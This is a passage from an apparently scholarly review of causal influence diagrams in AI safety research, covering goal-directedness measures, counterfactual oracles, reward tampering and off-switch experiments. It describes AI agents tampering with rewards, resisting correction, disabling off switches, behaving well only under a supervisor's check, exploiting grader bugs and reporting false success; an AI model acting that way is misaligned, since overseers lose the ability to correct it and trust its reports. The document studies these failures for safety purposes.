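Carey questioned the definition in a comment under the post by Kenton and colleagues. He wrote that it works well once someone has separated ordinary variables from mechanisms, but that a physical system doesn't come with that separation. He asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy, and whether an ant's decision to fight comes from a representation of a desire to save its queen. He doubted that such questions have right answers, and thought the definition showed how hard it is to identify agents more than how to identify them.

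Everitt replied that evolution would have given humans different reflexes under different conditions, so a spinal reflex stems from a decision by evolution, much as a thermostat reflects its designers' decisions. He said the same of the ant. He hoped to find a separate definition for "proper agents", which can adapt to a new environment without evolving again. His reply is consistent with the paper but makes the definition very broad. Natural selection shaped every organ in the body, so a kidney would qualify on the same grounds as the reflex.

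Everitt had a better answer for systems that face the same situation many times. In an example from an appendix to the paper, a program repeatedly picks a slot machine and receives a payout. Its rule for picking in the second round depends on what it picked and won in the first. If the analyst drops the first round's choice and payout from the diagram, a direct link appears from the rule for payouts to the program's second-round rule. She then merges the two rounds and gets a mechanised diagram without having to decide what the mechanisms are. This works because each round begins from the same situation. A recommender's users carry their changed opinions from one round into the next, so the analyst would first have to decide what counts as a repetition.

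Another reader went further, arguing that if nobody can intervene on a mechanism, and people know of it only through the variable it governs, then the modeller has invented it. Kenton and colleagues' advice partly supports this, since they say it should be clear how to measure and intervene on each mechanism. Such a mechanism can still be real, because people's opinions respond to posts in some particular way whether or not an experimenter can change how. But the analyst can only imagine the experiment, so its result is whatever she expects it to be.

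In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) add that the procedure does not define what a mechanism is. They show that the same model of a mouse can be written with or without mechanism variables, and that the procedure finds an agent only in the version that has them.

The problem is pressing for language models. Another reader described a model with fixed weights that acts in a simulated world. If someone lowers the gravity, the model detects the change, reasons about it and moves differently. Whether the model counts as an agent depends on how the analyst defines its policy, even though the weights, world and behaviour are the same under either definition. If the policy is the fixed function from everything the model has seen to its next move, it does not change with the gravity, so the model is not an agent. If the policy is the way the model moves once it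 has worked out how the world behaves, it does adapt, so the model is an agent.

Everitt once called it almost irrelevant whether practical algorithms for finding causes exist, but later said he had put this too strongly. He thinks it matters that the experiments are possible in principle, because this grounds people's thinking even if nobody runs them. He never intended the diagrams to be drawn automatically, and thinks their main value is in making informal philosophical arguments precise.

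This is a good answer to the complaint that the experiments are impractical. It also describes what happened with the actor-critic learner, where a thought experiment was enough to find the mistake. It doesn't answer the gravity example, where the experiment is easy to run and everyone would agree on what the model did. They would disagree about which part of the model to call its policy. Stating that disagreement precisely is useful, but the formalism doesn't settle it.

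### Scores instead of labels

MacDermott and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by dropping mechanism variables and replacing the yes-or-no verdict with a score. Their starting point is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us to predict it. They take a candidate utility function and, for each level of expected utility the system could achieve, find the most random policy that achieves it. The score is the accuracy of whichever of these policies best predicts the system's behaviour, minus the accuracy of guessing at random:

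$$\mathrm{MEG}_{U}(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{D} \left(\log \pi'(D \mid \mathrm{Pa}^D) - \log \frac{1}{|\mathrm{dom}(D)|}\right)\right],$$

where $\pi$ is the system's actual policy, $\pi'$ ranges over those most random policies, and $|\mathrm{dom}(D)|$ is the number of options at decision $D$.

In their version of the mouse game, the mouse can tell which side the cheese is on. If it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction has an accuracy of 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50. A random guess has an accuracy of log 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese gets the maximum score, 0.69, and so does one that always runs away from it, because its behaviour is just as predictable from the same utility function.

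If the analyst doesn't know the utility function, she can search for the one that gives the highest score. MacDermott and colleagues tested this on a grid with a cliff along one edge, using policies that were optimal for goal regions of one to four squares. The score for the true reward fell from 37.8 with one goal square to 18.9 with four, because reaching an easier goal is weaker evidence of deliberate pursuit. The score for the best-fitting utility function stayed between 32 and 36. The optimal policy always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal than the real one explained its behaviour better. An analyst who relied on the search could easily draw the wrong utility node.

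The scores also depend on the choice of variables, as MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge. Any policy without randomness gets the maximum score for pursuing its own actions, so measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes would be uninformative. If a system pursues something that nobody thought to measure, its score can be misleadingly low. MacDermott and colleagues also prove that if some variables block every route from the decision to a target, the score for those variables is at least as high as for the target. In the icy version of the game, the mouse would therefore score at least as highly for seeking a position as for seeking cheese. Kenton and colleagues' test could distinguish these two goals by cutting the arrow between position and cheese.

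### Motivation and ability in language models

A low score can also mean that the system is incapable, not that it lacks the goal. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by asking how much of its ability a model uses:

$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[R_{\pi}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\mathrm{random}}]}{\mathbb{E}[R_{\mathrm{able}}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\mathrm{random}}]}.$$

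$R_{\pi}$ is what the model achieves, $R_{\mathrm{random}}$ is what random actions would achieve, and $R_{\mathrm{able}}$ is what the model would achieve if it fully used its abilities. A score of 1 means that the model fully uses its abilities.

In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two of several blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. It could measure a block as often as it liked, but each measurement had a typical error of 10%. The researchers separately asked the model only to estimate a block's height, and recorded its errors. They then simulated the towers it would have built if it had estimated heights equally well in the main task. A tower of two randomly chosen blocks is 15 cm high on average. If a model's estimates were good enough to build 17 cm towers but it built 16 cm towers, it would score 0.5.

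Everitt and colleagues ran eight models 30 times on each task and subtask, with three, four and five blocks. Most fell short of full goal-directedness, especially when they had to gather information. Every model took fewer measurements per block when estimating heights was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block only once, even though its output included a remark that it should probably take more measurements. Telling one model to "really go for it" helped a little. The models ranked similarly across the tasks, which suggests that the score measures a fairly stable property of a model. All eight models date from early 2025 or before, so their scores are weak evidence about current models.

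This does measure something the diagrams assume, since the graphical rules rely on an agent that behaves optimally. But the experimenters chose the goal and put it in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues note that developers may also have trained the models to keep their answers short, which could conflict with careful measuring. A low score may therefore reflect a different goal, and the method doesn't identify what that goal is.

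### Whether there is a goal to find

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that a score shows only how well a model fits a system. Their strongest argument is about how finely to describe a goal. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece of cheese, any cheese, or relief from hunger, and the possible refinements are endless. The problem of granularity therefore also arises within the utility node.

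Rajcic and Søgaard's counterexamples to MacDermott and colleagues are less convincing. They imagine a mouse that ends up in a black hole whichever way it goes, so that moving at random looks the same as pursuing the black hole. But under MacDermott and colleagues' definition, this mouse always scores 0 for goal-directedness, because every policy earns the same utility. For a similar maze with no cheese, Rajcic and Søgaard object that 0 is also the highest possible score, so all behaviour is equally goal-directed. That seems acceptable, because no behaviour in that maze could be evidence of wanting cheese.

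They also doubt that researchers can find goals by looking inside a system. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They take this to show that very different weights can implement the same goal, but concede that the choice of classifier may explain the result. The experiment also tested only weights, not the activations a network produces while working on a task.

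Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, did look at activations. They had the language model GPT-OSS-20B navigate to a goal square on grids from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15, with varying numbers of walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid did not significantly change its performance. When it needed a key to open a door on the way, it succeeded every time.

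The model also tended to move towards useless keys. When there was no door, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves were towards the key. When two routes were equally short, it picked up a useless key on one of them in 67.3% of runs. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. A diagram whose only utility is reaching the goal square would not represent this tendency.

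The researchers then trained a small network, called a probe, to reconstruct the grid from the model's activations. It identified about 70% of squares correctly, but located the goal and the model's own position only roughly. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were suboptimal on the real grid were optimal on the reconstructed one. Arghal and colleagues infer that many of the model's failures came from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness. This is plausible but should be discounted somewhat, because two of the four possible moves are often optimal, so some bad moves will be optimal on an inaccurate grid by chance.

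Reading information from activations doesn't show that the model uses it. When the researchers altered activations to move the goal or the model's position, the model's choices changed only if they altered every layer at once, and only at certain points in the text. They leave the causal link between the internal map and behaviour as an open problem. They also chose in advance what the probe should look for (walls, open squares, the goal and the model's position), so it could not have revealed a goal they hadn't thought of.

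*Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) makes progress on both points. It studies models writing programs, where a goal such as sorting a list breaks down into smaller steps, and identifies model components that encode the next step before the model writes it. Transferring this encoding can make the model carry out the same step in a different programming language, which is evidence that the encoding affects behaviour and isn't tied to particular words. A probe then turns the encoding into a description in ordinary language, so researchers don't need to list the possible goals beforehand. The descriptions are also informative outside programming, including about a misaligned model's intentions.

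This comes closer than any behavioural score to finding a goal inside a system. But it doesn't establish that the goal belongs in a utility node, because an encoded step might be only the next item in a routine. Researchers could apply Kenton and colleagues' test by changing what the step leads to and checking whether the model then chooses a different step.

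## Comparing training setups by their diagrams

An engineer choosing between two ways of training a system may not need a correct diagram of the whole world. Everitt and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that the people who train a machine-learning system know what objective it optimises and what information it can access. They therefore know which arrows lead into the utility node and the decision. The uncertain arrows, such as those for how people react, are the same for both designs if both will run in the same world. The engineer can keep those fixed, change only the arrows she controls, and see which incentives disappear.

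Comparing training setups is the strongest practical defence of the diagrams. If a designer gets one diagram from another by deleting arrows, every directed path in the smaller diagram also exists in the larger one, so the smaller one can't admit an instrumental control incentive that the larger one lacks. This remains true if she has overlooked an arrow and adds it to both. The added arrow may remove the safer design's advantage, but it can't make that design worse than the other. The argument also works if she moves the start of an arrow to a variable that gets its value before the decision, because no path from the decision can pass through that variable.

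The argument doesn't extend to value of information, because withholding the high school from the grade predictor made information about race newly valuable.

### An answer that is read or rewarded, but never both

Suppose investors ask a question-answering system whether a company will go bankrupt within a week, and the system's reward depends on whether its answer proves right. If it predicts bankruptcy, investors may pull out and cause it. The diagram has a path from the answer through the state of the world to the reward, so it admits an instrumental control incentive on that state.

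Stuart Armstrong proposed a remedy, the counterfactual oracle, in *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017). After someone submits a question, a biased coin determines what happens to the answer.

| Mode | What happens | Arrows this cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Read | People read the answer, and the reward is 0 whether or not it is right | every arrow into the reward |
| Reward | Nobody reads the answer, and a machine later compares it with the truth and gives a reward of 1 or −1 | the arrow from the answer to the state of the world |

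As an invented example, the company fails with probability 0.95 if people read a prediction that it will fail, and with probability 0.1 otherwise. An ordinary system gets an average reward of 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9 for predicting failure and 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 for predicting survival, so it does best by predicting failure, which makes the company likely to fail. The oracle can earn a reward only when nobody reads its answer. In that case, predicting failure gets an average of 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, while predicting survival still gets 0.8. The oracle therefore predicts survival, and is right nine times out of ten when people do read its answer.

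The engineers make both cuts themselves, so they don't need to know how investors think. In read mode, nothing affects the reward, so the rule excludes an incentive on the state of the world, whatever the rest of the diagram looks like.

The coin is harder to draw because a single diagram of both modes must include the arrow from the answer to the world, which is active in read mode, and the arrow from the world to the reward, which is active in reward mode. The rule then admits an incentive on the state of the world, even though the two arrows are never active together. Everitt and colleagues list this as a general limitation of the diagrams, which are poorly suited to cases where the value of one variable determines which arrows exist.

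*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* avoids the false alarm by drawing two copies of the world. The answer affects the actual world, but the reward depends on a counterfactual world in which nobody reads the answer. So no path runs from the answer through either world to the reward. The diagram is accurate, but only someone who already understood why the oracle works would have thought to draw it this way.

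The system must be unable to tell which mode it is in, but neither the pair of diagrams nor the two-world version shows this requirement. If the system could tell, every answer would be equally good in read mode, including one that ruins the company.

The version with two worlds does show the design's drawback, because the world that determines the reward isn't the one the readers live in. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) objects that the assumption that nobody reads the answer is false once someone has read it, so the answer can describe the wrong world. Suppose an epidemic is 80% likely if nobody sees a forecast, but only 20% likely if people read a warning and take precautions. The oracle predicts an epidemic, and when people read that prediction, it is wrong 80% of the time.

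The alternative is to ask what will happen once people have read the answer, but that question can have several correct answers. If a forecast of a 10% risk of bankruptcy keeps a company's lenders calm and a forecast of 90% makes them panic, each forecast may be accurate once published. A system that picks one of them is also picking how likely the company is to go bankrupt. For systems whose answers people always read, Armstrong's paper recommends asking only questions whose best answer is the same whether or not the system gives it, which rules out the bankruptcy question.

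### Errors in both diagrams

Suppose the engineers overlooked the company's suppliers, who also read forecasts and stop deliveries to companies that seem likely to fail. Both diagrams lack this channel, but the omission doesn't affect the comparison. The suppliers react only to answers they have read, so reward mode blocks their influence as well as the investors'.

A more serious problem arises if some of the supposedly unread answers reach investors. Let $\ell$ be the share that do. In reward mode, a prediction of failure then comes true with probability $0.95\ell + 0.1(1-\ell)$, so its average reward is $-0.8 + 1.7\ell$. A prediction of survival still gets 0.8, so the oracle's best answer changes only if more than 94% of answers leak. Under the graphical rule, however, the oracle loses its advantage as soon as any answer can leak, because the path through the world is open again. An engineer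 who relied on the rule alone would therefore discard a design that still worked well.

The ranking can reverse if one design opens a channel that neither diagram includes. In one design, nobody may see the oracle's answer before it is marked, so a machine must mark it. Suppose a bug makes the machine always award 1 for a certain string of characters. In the ordinary design, a person marks the answers and gives −1 for gibberish.

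| Question and overlooked channel | Ordinary system's best answer | Oracle's best answer |
|---|---|---|
| Bankruptcy, nothing overlooked | will fail (0.9 against 0.8) | will survive (0.8 against −0.8) |
| Bankruptcy, half of unread answers leak | will fail (0.9 against 0.8) | will survive (0.8 against 0.05) |
| Bankruptcy, all unread answers leak | will fail (0.9 against 0.8) | will fail (0.9 against 0.8) |
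| Tomorrow's weather, bug in the marking machine | honest forecast, right 80% of the time (0.6 against −1) | the string that triggers the bug (1 against 0.6) |

Reading a forecast can't change tomorrow's weather, so the ordinary system was safe for that question and the oracle is now worse. Both original diagrams had a single arrow from the answer to the reward, and neither had a node for the marker. The engineers knew about the arrow because they built that connection, but they didn't know all the ways the answer could affect the reward.

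So the defence works for errors about the shared world, but not for errors about the parts that differ between the designs. The engineers know those parts best, but the parts are also the newest, and a safety measure often needs extra machinery that nobody has tested for long.

Comparing diagrams cannot distinguish between designs that have the same arrows. *The Veto Variable* (2026) considers a person who can override an AI system and bases her decision on what she observes. The system could earn her trust by behaving well, or it could manipulate what she sees. Both would affect her decision through her observations, so the rule admits an instrumental control incentive on those observations in either case.

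### Three ways to treat a reward function

Reward tampering means that an agent interferes with the process that produces its rewards instead of doing its task. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) studies it in a small grid world where an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants only diamonds there, but the reward function initially rewards rocks by mistake. If the agent visits the user's square, the user corrects the mistake. The agent can also step on two other squares, which flip the sign of the reward for rocks and for diamonds.

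A standard learner maximises whatever rewards it will receive. Its actions can change the later reward function and, through it, later rewards, so its diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on that function. The learner's best policy is to make both signs positive and then collect everything.

One remedy is for the agent to judge all future outcomes by its current reward function. In the diagram, the engineer redraws each arrow from a later reward function to a later reward so that it starts at the current function. If the agent anticipates that a changed reward function would change its own later actions, there is still a path from its action through the later reward function and its later action to the outcome. It has reason to preserve its current function, so it avoids the user and gathers rocks. If it plans as though it will always follow its current function, that path disappears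 too, so it lets the user correct it and gathers diamonds.

The other main remedy makes the rewards depend directly on what the user wants, which is a hidden variable that the agent can't influence. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning works this way. The user's corrections are evidence about that variable and affect the rewards only by informing the agent's later actions. The agent's only reason to influence the corrections is therefore to make them more informative. In the grid world, the agent goes to the user as soon as possible and then gathers diamonds.

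| Agent | Reason to influence its reward function or the user's feedback | Best policy in the grid world | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard learner | higher rewards | flips a sign, then collects rocks and diamonds | doesn't do the task |
| Current function, anticipating changes | to preserve the function | avoids the user and gathers rocks | resists correction |
| Current function, ignoring changes | none | accepts correction and gathers diamonds | inconsistent over time, with little reason to learn |
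| Hidden reward | better information | visits the user, then gathers diamonds | has to infer what it can't observe |

An agent that ignores future changes can contradict itself. It may spend many steps pushing rocks into the goal area, then push them out again after the user corrects it. It also has no reason to seek a correction or prepare for one, and in the grid world it gets corrected only because it takes no extra steps to avoid the user. An agent with a hidden reward can plan for several things the user might want, so it may be more careful about side effects.

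That agent has a different problem, which is that its designers have to specify how the user's feedback relates to the hidden rewards. The agent never observes those rewards, so it can't learn the relationship from experience. Suppose it starts out 90% sure that the user wants rocks, and the user then asks for diamonds. If the designers assumed that users say the wrong thing one time in ten, the agent ends up 50% sure that the user wants diamonds. If they assumed one time in a hundred, it ends up 92% sure. A bad assumption could lead it to ignore a genuine correction. Its incentive to get information could also be harmful, for example if it leads the agent to interrogate the user forcefully.

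Everitt and colleagues also describe a way to avoid specifying how feedback relates to the hidden reward. The agent predicts what its reward function would have become if it had followed a fixed, safe policy, and optimises the predicted function. But it may ignore a correction that the user would not have made under the safe policy.

The diagrams helped expose the assumptions behind the remedies, as well as presenting them side by side. The conclusions about the remedy based on the current reward function depend on missing arrows, including the one from the reward function to the rest of the world. Everitt and colleagues say such assumptions would be easy to miss without careful causal modelling, and that they correspond to real ways of failing. For example, other agents might inspect this agent's reward function and cooperate only if they liked it, which would give the agent a reason to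 change the function to impress them. If we add the arrow from the reward function to the rest of the world to every diagram, even the agent that ignores future changes has a path through its later reward function to its reward, and it no longer ranks above the standard learner under the rule.

This case answers the sceptic better than the recommender example did. The analysts already suspected tampering, but having to justify each missing arrow led them to a failure that isn't apparent from the remedy's simple description ("use the current reward function"). They could have found it without a diagram, but a list of missing arrows is a good place to look for such failures.

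### The objective that training installs

In these comparisons, the utility node represents the objective that the engineers chose. Everitt and colleagues say that their analysis concerns only outer alignment (whether the training objective rewards what the designers want), not inner alignment (whether the trained system pursues that objective). Engineers can therefore know which variables directly affect the number that their training program maximises without knowing what the resulting system will pursue.

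*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) lists several ways a system trained only to make accurate predictions could come to steer events, even if training never adjusts it based on the effects of its predictions.

- The system might learn to search through possible predictions and choose the one with the best expected score, including predictions that make themselves come true.
- Its developers might repeatedly keep the versions that score best, and some of those might score well because of their influence.
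- It might train only on historical data, then behave differently when it can affect the outcome.

The developers select the versions, so they could represent that selection with an extra arrow. The other two possibilities depend on what the system learns, so no arrow in the training setup represents them.

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose to address this problem by training a system to predict the consequences of actions without giving it any stake in them. It learns from a fixed dataset, and nothing in the training objective, the updates or the selection of versions may depend on what happens after anyone uses its predictions. They say the main benefit of a causal model is that it lets them disconnect the training signal from future outcomes. This is the same kind of cut as in the counterfactual oracle.

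Much of Bengio and colleagues' safety argument concerns what is needed besides removing the explicit signal. They argue that a dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. They also argue that such predictors are rare among those that training could start from, and that training does not directly favour them. They prove that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor if these claims about rarity and training hold. The proof's premises include the missing arrow and the rarity of dangerous predictors, but a diagram can show only the first of these.

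The design also shows how a channel can reopen. A published forecast has to account for its own effects to be accurate, so Bengio and colleagues require that the predictor still make the same forecast after taking its publication into account. They acknowledge that several forecasts may meet this requirement, or none. If several do, whatever selects one of them influences the outcome, even though no reward depends on it.

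Comparing training objectives is still worthwhile. If an objective rewards tampering, training pushes the agent towards tampering, and better training makes tampering more likely. Removing that reward removes the push, but the system may still learn to tamper for other reasons.

### Whether the diagrams found the remedies or explained them

The history favours the sceptic, since Everitt and colleagues say that most of the remedies in their reward-tampering paper had already appeared in the literature. They trace the idea of using the current reward function to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who proposed it in 2007 for programs that can rewrite their own code. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning dates from 2016. Armstrong described the counterfactual oracle two years before anyone drew its influence diagram, and Everitt and colleagues present their analysis of it as an elegant way to re-establish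 known results.

The defender can reply that the diagrams show what these remedies have in common. Every remedy in the reward-tampering paper, except a reward that depends on the agent's entire history, either evaluates the future with the current version of some variable or relies on a hidden variable that the agent can't influence. Someone who knows this can apply either approach to other variables.

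Everitt and colleagues compare training setups by their diagrams. In another version of the grid world, the agent can fool the reward function by taping pictures of diamonds to its camera lens. Bill Hibbard had proposed in 2012 that rewards should depend on the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its observations. But the agent forms its beliefs with a predictive model, which can change just as a reward function can. The diagram shows that an agent that anticipates such changes may have reason to protect its predictive model from them, while one that ignores them doesn't. The same analysis suggests a combined design, in which the agent infers a hidden reward but ignores future changes to the way it learns. If the inference goes wrong, the user can replace the learning process and the agent has no reason to resist.

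These results do more than redescribe old proposals, but they were still theoretical. The authors named turning the principles into practical algorithms as an important next step.

Koen Holtman, who criticised the diagram of the weapons game, also built agents from diagrams. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) treats a diagram as a specification for an agent, not as a theory about the world. The agent learns a model of the world, plans in an altered copy of it, and then carries out the chosen action in the real world. To make the agent indifferent to a variable, the designer finds every path from the agent's actions through that variable to a utility node, then deletes or reroutes arrows until no such path remains. The arrows in the altered diagram are correct by construction because the agent's own program plans with that diagram. Holtman calls the resulting guarantee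 "almost a tautology".

Holtman's main example is an agent that makes paperclips and has a terminal through which people can replace its reward function. It can make 10 paperclips now, or it can use the terminal to install a function that gives a reward of $10^{10000}$ at the next step. An ordinary planner takes over the terminal. Holtman reroutes the arrows so that the original function determines all the rewards in the planning model. The agent then gains nothing by taking over the terminal, so it makes paperclips.

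The agent behaves exactly like one that Holtman had designed earlier without diagrams, by adding a complicated balancing term to its rewards. The diagram did make the design clearer, because safety properties that had needed dense proofs can now be seen at a glance.

The diagram also left out the metal in the terminal. The agent could turn that metal into paperclips, so it has a reason to want the terminal even though it is indifferent to the terminal's signal. Holtman noticed this and suggested putting the terminal far from the factory and giving the agent cheaper scrap nearby. The guarantee about the diagram was still correct, but it covered only the signal.

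Later designs show the influence of the diagrams, though it is unclear whether they started from them. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose training an agent on immediate rewards plus an overseer's judgement of whether each step will prove useful. They explain in words why this removes the reward for multi-step tricks, then formalise the point with a causal influence diagram. They describe the proof as straightforward given the diagram. However, they note that the redesigned recommender from 2021 can be seen as a special case of their method. Farquhar had also worked with the diagrams before, on path-specific objectives, so the diagrams may have shaped the idea before he drew this one.

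*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026), on long-lived personal AI agents, reaches a similar conclusion from an equation. If an agent gets a bonus for reporting success and nobody checks the report, it always reports success and makes no effort. The designer therefore has to make the bonus depend on a verified outcome. A diagram would show this change as an arrow to the bonus from the outcome instead of the report, but the equation also shows that the agent's effort falls to zero without it.

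## Testing the diagrams' predictions on trained systems

Even if a diagram only restates an analyst's assumptions, the trained system's behaviour can show that they are wrong. Training might not produce the best policy, or the system might earn its reward through a channel the analyst didn't draw. Experiments can reveal such failures when proofs about the diagram can't, but researchers have run only a few experiments, mostly in small artificial environments.

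### Agents that people can override

The earliest of these experiments used algorithms that are simple by today's standards. In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) studied reinforcement-learning agents whose actions a supervisor sometimes overrides. Such an agent might steer towards situations where nobody can override it, for example by disabling its off switch. It might also disguise its policy so that the supervisor sees nothing to object to.

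In Langlois and Everitt's diagram, the decision is the agent's whole policy. The rule for overriding is a chance node with arrows to the actions and to the policy, since the agent can learn the rule from experience. The diagram allows for both kinds of avoidance. But some learning algorithms leave overriding out of their calculations, so Langlois and Everitt worked out what each algorithm would do.

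- Q-learning estimates the value of an action by adding its reward to the value of the best action in the next state, whether or not the supervisor would allow that action.
- Sarsa uses one particular next action instead of the best one. In virtual Sarsa, this is the action that the agent's own policy picks. In empirical Sarsa, it is the action that actually happens, after any override.
- Black-box optimisation tries out whole policies and keeps those that earn the most reward.

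Q-learning looks for values that satisfy

$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[\max_{a'} Q(s',a')\big],$$

where $s$ is the current state, $a$ the action, $R$ the reward, $s'$ the next state and $\gamma$ a discount on later rewards. The overriding rule appears nowhere in this equation. If Q-learning tries every action in every state often enough, it therefore converges to the policy that would be best if nobody ever overrode the agent. The same is true of virtual Sarsa. Langlois and Everitt represent both algorithms with a second diagram, which has no arrow from the overriding rule to the actions and admits neither kind of avoidance. Empirical Sarsa allows for later overrides but not for an override of its current action, so it has reason to disable an off switch but not to disguise its policy.

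They tested these predictions in two existing gridworlds. In one, the agent walks to a goal through a square where a supervisor stops it half the time, unless it has first pressed a button that disables the off switch. In the other, a bottle of whisky stands on the agent's path. Drinking it earns a small reward, but afterwards a random move, usually away from the goal, replaces the agent's chosen action 90% of the time.

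| Algorithm | Predicted to avoid situations with overriding | Disabled the off switch | Drank the whisky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | no | no | yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | no | no | yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | yes | yes | no |
| Black-box optimisation | yes | yes | no |

The final policies matched the predictions. During training, individual runs of virtual Sarsa switched between strategies in the off-switch game, which Langlois and Everitt attribute to a fixed learning rate. The algorithms that safely leave the off switch alone also drink the whisky, because they don't account for losing control of their actions in either game.

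Langlois and Everitt designed a third game to test for disguise. The agent chooses between doing a task in simulation and doing it for real, but ends up in the other setting a tenth of the time. Completing the task earns 0 in simulation and 2 for real, while exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 1 more in either setting. If the agent enters the real setting, a supervisor first checks what it would do in simulation. If it would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent receives −3. The averages below follow from these rules.

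| Algorithm | Setting it chooses | In simulation | For real | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, virtual Sarsa | real | exploits | tries to exploit, and the supervisor aborts | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | simulation | exploits | tries to exploit, and the supervisor aborts | 0.6 |
| Black-box optimisation | real | completes the task | exploits | 2.7 |

An honest agent would score 1.8 on average. Agents trained with black-box optimisation scored higher by behaving well only in the simulation, which the diagram had shown was possible. For each algorithm, all 100 training runs ended the same way. Langlois and Everitt suggest that the low-scoring agents are the safest, because they make the flaw in the reward obvious to the supervisor.

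These results also count against an earlier explanation of why algorithms respond differently to overriding. Earlier researchers had found that Sarsa responded to it while Q-learning ignored it. They suspected this was because Sarsa learns about the policy it is currently following and Q-learning doesn't. But Virtual Sarsa also learns about its current policy, and it ignores overriding, as Q-learning does.

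This prediction came mostly from the algebra. Langlois and Everitt worked out from the equations what each algorithm converges to, then drew a diagram to match. They couldn't draw a complete single-decision diagram for empirical Sarsa, because its equations don't describe a well-defined optimisation problem and sometimes have no solution. The diagrams did help distinguish the two kinds of avoidance, which depend on different paths.

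An analyst who had drawn only the real environment, with correct arrows and the right reward, would have expected all four algorithms to disable the off switch, but two did not. Kenton and colleagues later redrew the problem with mechanism nodes, where an arrow runs from the overriding rule to the policy only if the algorithm adapts to overriding. But the analyst still has to study the algorithm or run the experiment to know whether to draw that arrow.

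Langlois and Everitt also tried REINFORCE, an early policy-gradient algorithm, on a game with three actions, worth 1, 0 and −1. The environment in this game favours whichever actions the policy makes unlikely. Black-box optimisation averaged 0.55, and Q-learning and both forms of Sarsa averaged −0.46. REINFORCE settled on a different policy from the others and averaged −0.54. Langlois and Everitt left its behaviour for future work, so their predictions don't cover policy-gradient algorithms, which engineers now use to train language models.

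### Ignoring the gain from one route

In 2022, Farquhar and colleagues tested the path-specific objectives that they had proposed for what they call delicate variables. These are variables, such as a user's preferences, that are easy to manipulate deliberately and for which it is hard to write a good reward. The agent scores each action $a$ by

$$U_{\pi,\,a,\,Z_{\bar a}},$$

which is the utility it would get if it took $a$ and then followed policy $\pi$, but the delicate variables $Z$ took the values they would have had after a default action $\bar a$. In the diagram of this calculation, no path leads from the action to the delicate variables, so the rule excludes an instrumental control incentive on them.

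The score describes a situation that never occurs, in which a user sees one set of posts but has the preferences that another set would have produced. Farquhar and colleagues point out that, beyond a single time step, experiments generally can't determine such a quantity without further assumptions. Designers have to calculate it in a simulator or approximate it. They can simulate a trusted default policy, assume a rule for how the delicate variables normally change, or freeze those variables at their current values.

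The first experiment is a small game in which an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns a reward of 1. The short path earns 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person. An agent that treats the person's position as fixed in its calculations calculates no benefit from pushing, so it takes the long path.

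If the agent also makes a random move one time in ten, it sometimes pushes the person into the river by accident. It then takes the short path, because it now plans from the person's new position, and its average reward rises to 1.43. Farquhar and colleagues think such flexibility is often desirable, although one might object that the agent benefits from an accident it caused.

The second experiment simulates recommenders for ten types of user and ten types of article. Users become more interested in whatever they see, and satisfied users visit more often. Each recommender learns to predict clicks. Every ten steps, copies of the most successful recommenders replace the least successful ones. This selection rewards recommenders that make their users more predictable. Farquhar and colleagues used each of the three approximations in turn to calculate the selection scores as though the recommendations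 had not changed users' preferences.

Across 100 runs, all three reduced the drift in users' preferences without meaningfully reducing accuracy. They didn't affect users' loyalty, which the designers had not treated as delicate. Each increased training time by less than 15%.

But preferences kept drifting. Even random recommendations changed them somewhat, and accurate ones changed them faster, because an accurate recommender keeps showing people the same topics. The diagram doesn't rule this out, since it excludes only an incentive to change preferences. The experiment is good evidence that removing the incentive changes what the system does but can leave much of the harm in place.

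### Training each step on its own

The most substantial tests concern *MONA*, the method that Farquhar and colleagues proposed in 2025 for training an agent without letting later outcomes reward earlier steps. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In ordinary reinforcement learning, training pushes the agent to maximise its current reward plus the rewards it expects later. With MONA, it maximises only

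$$r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a),$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The overseer has to judge the action without seeing how things turn out.

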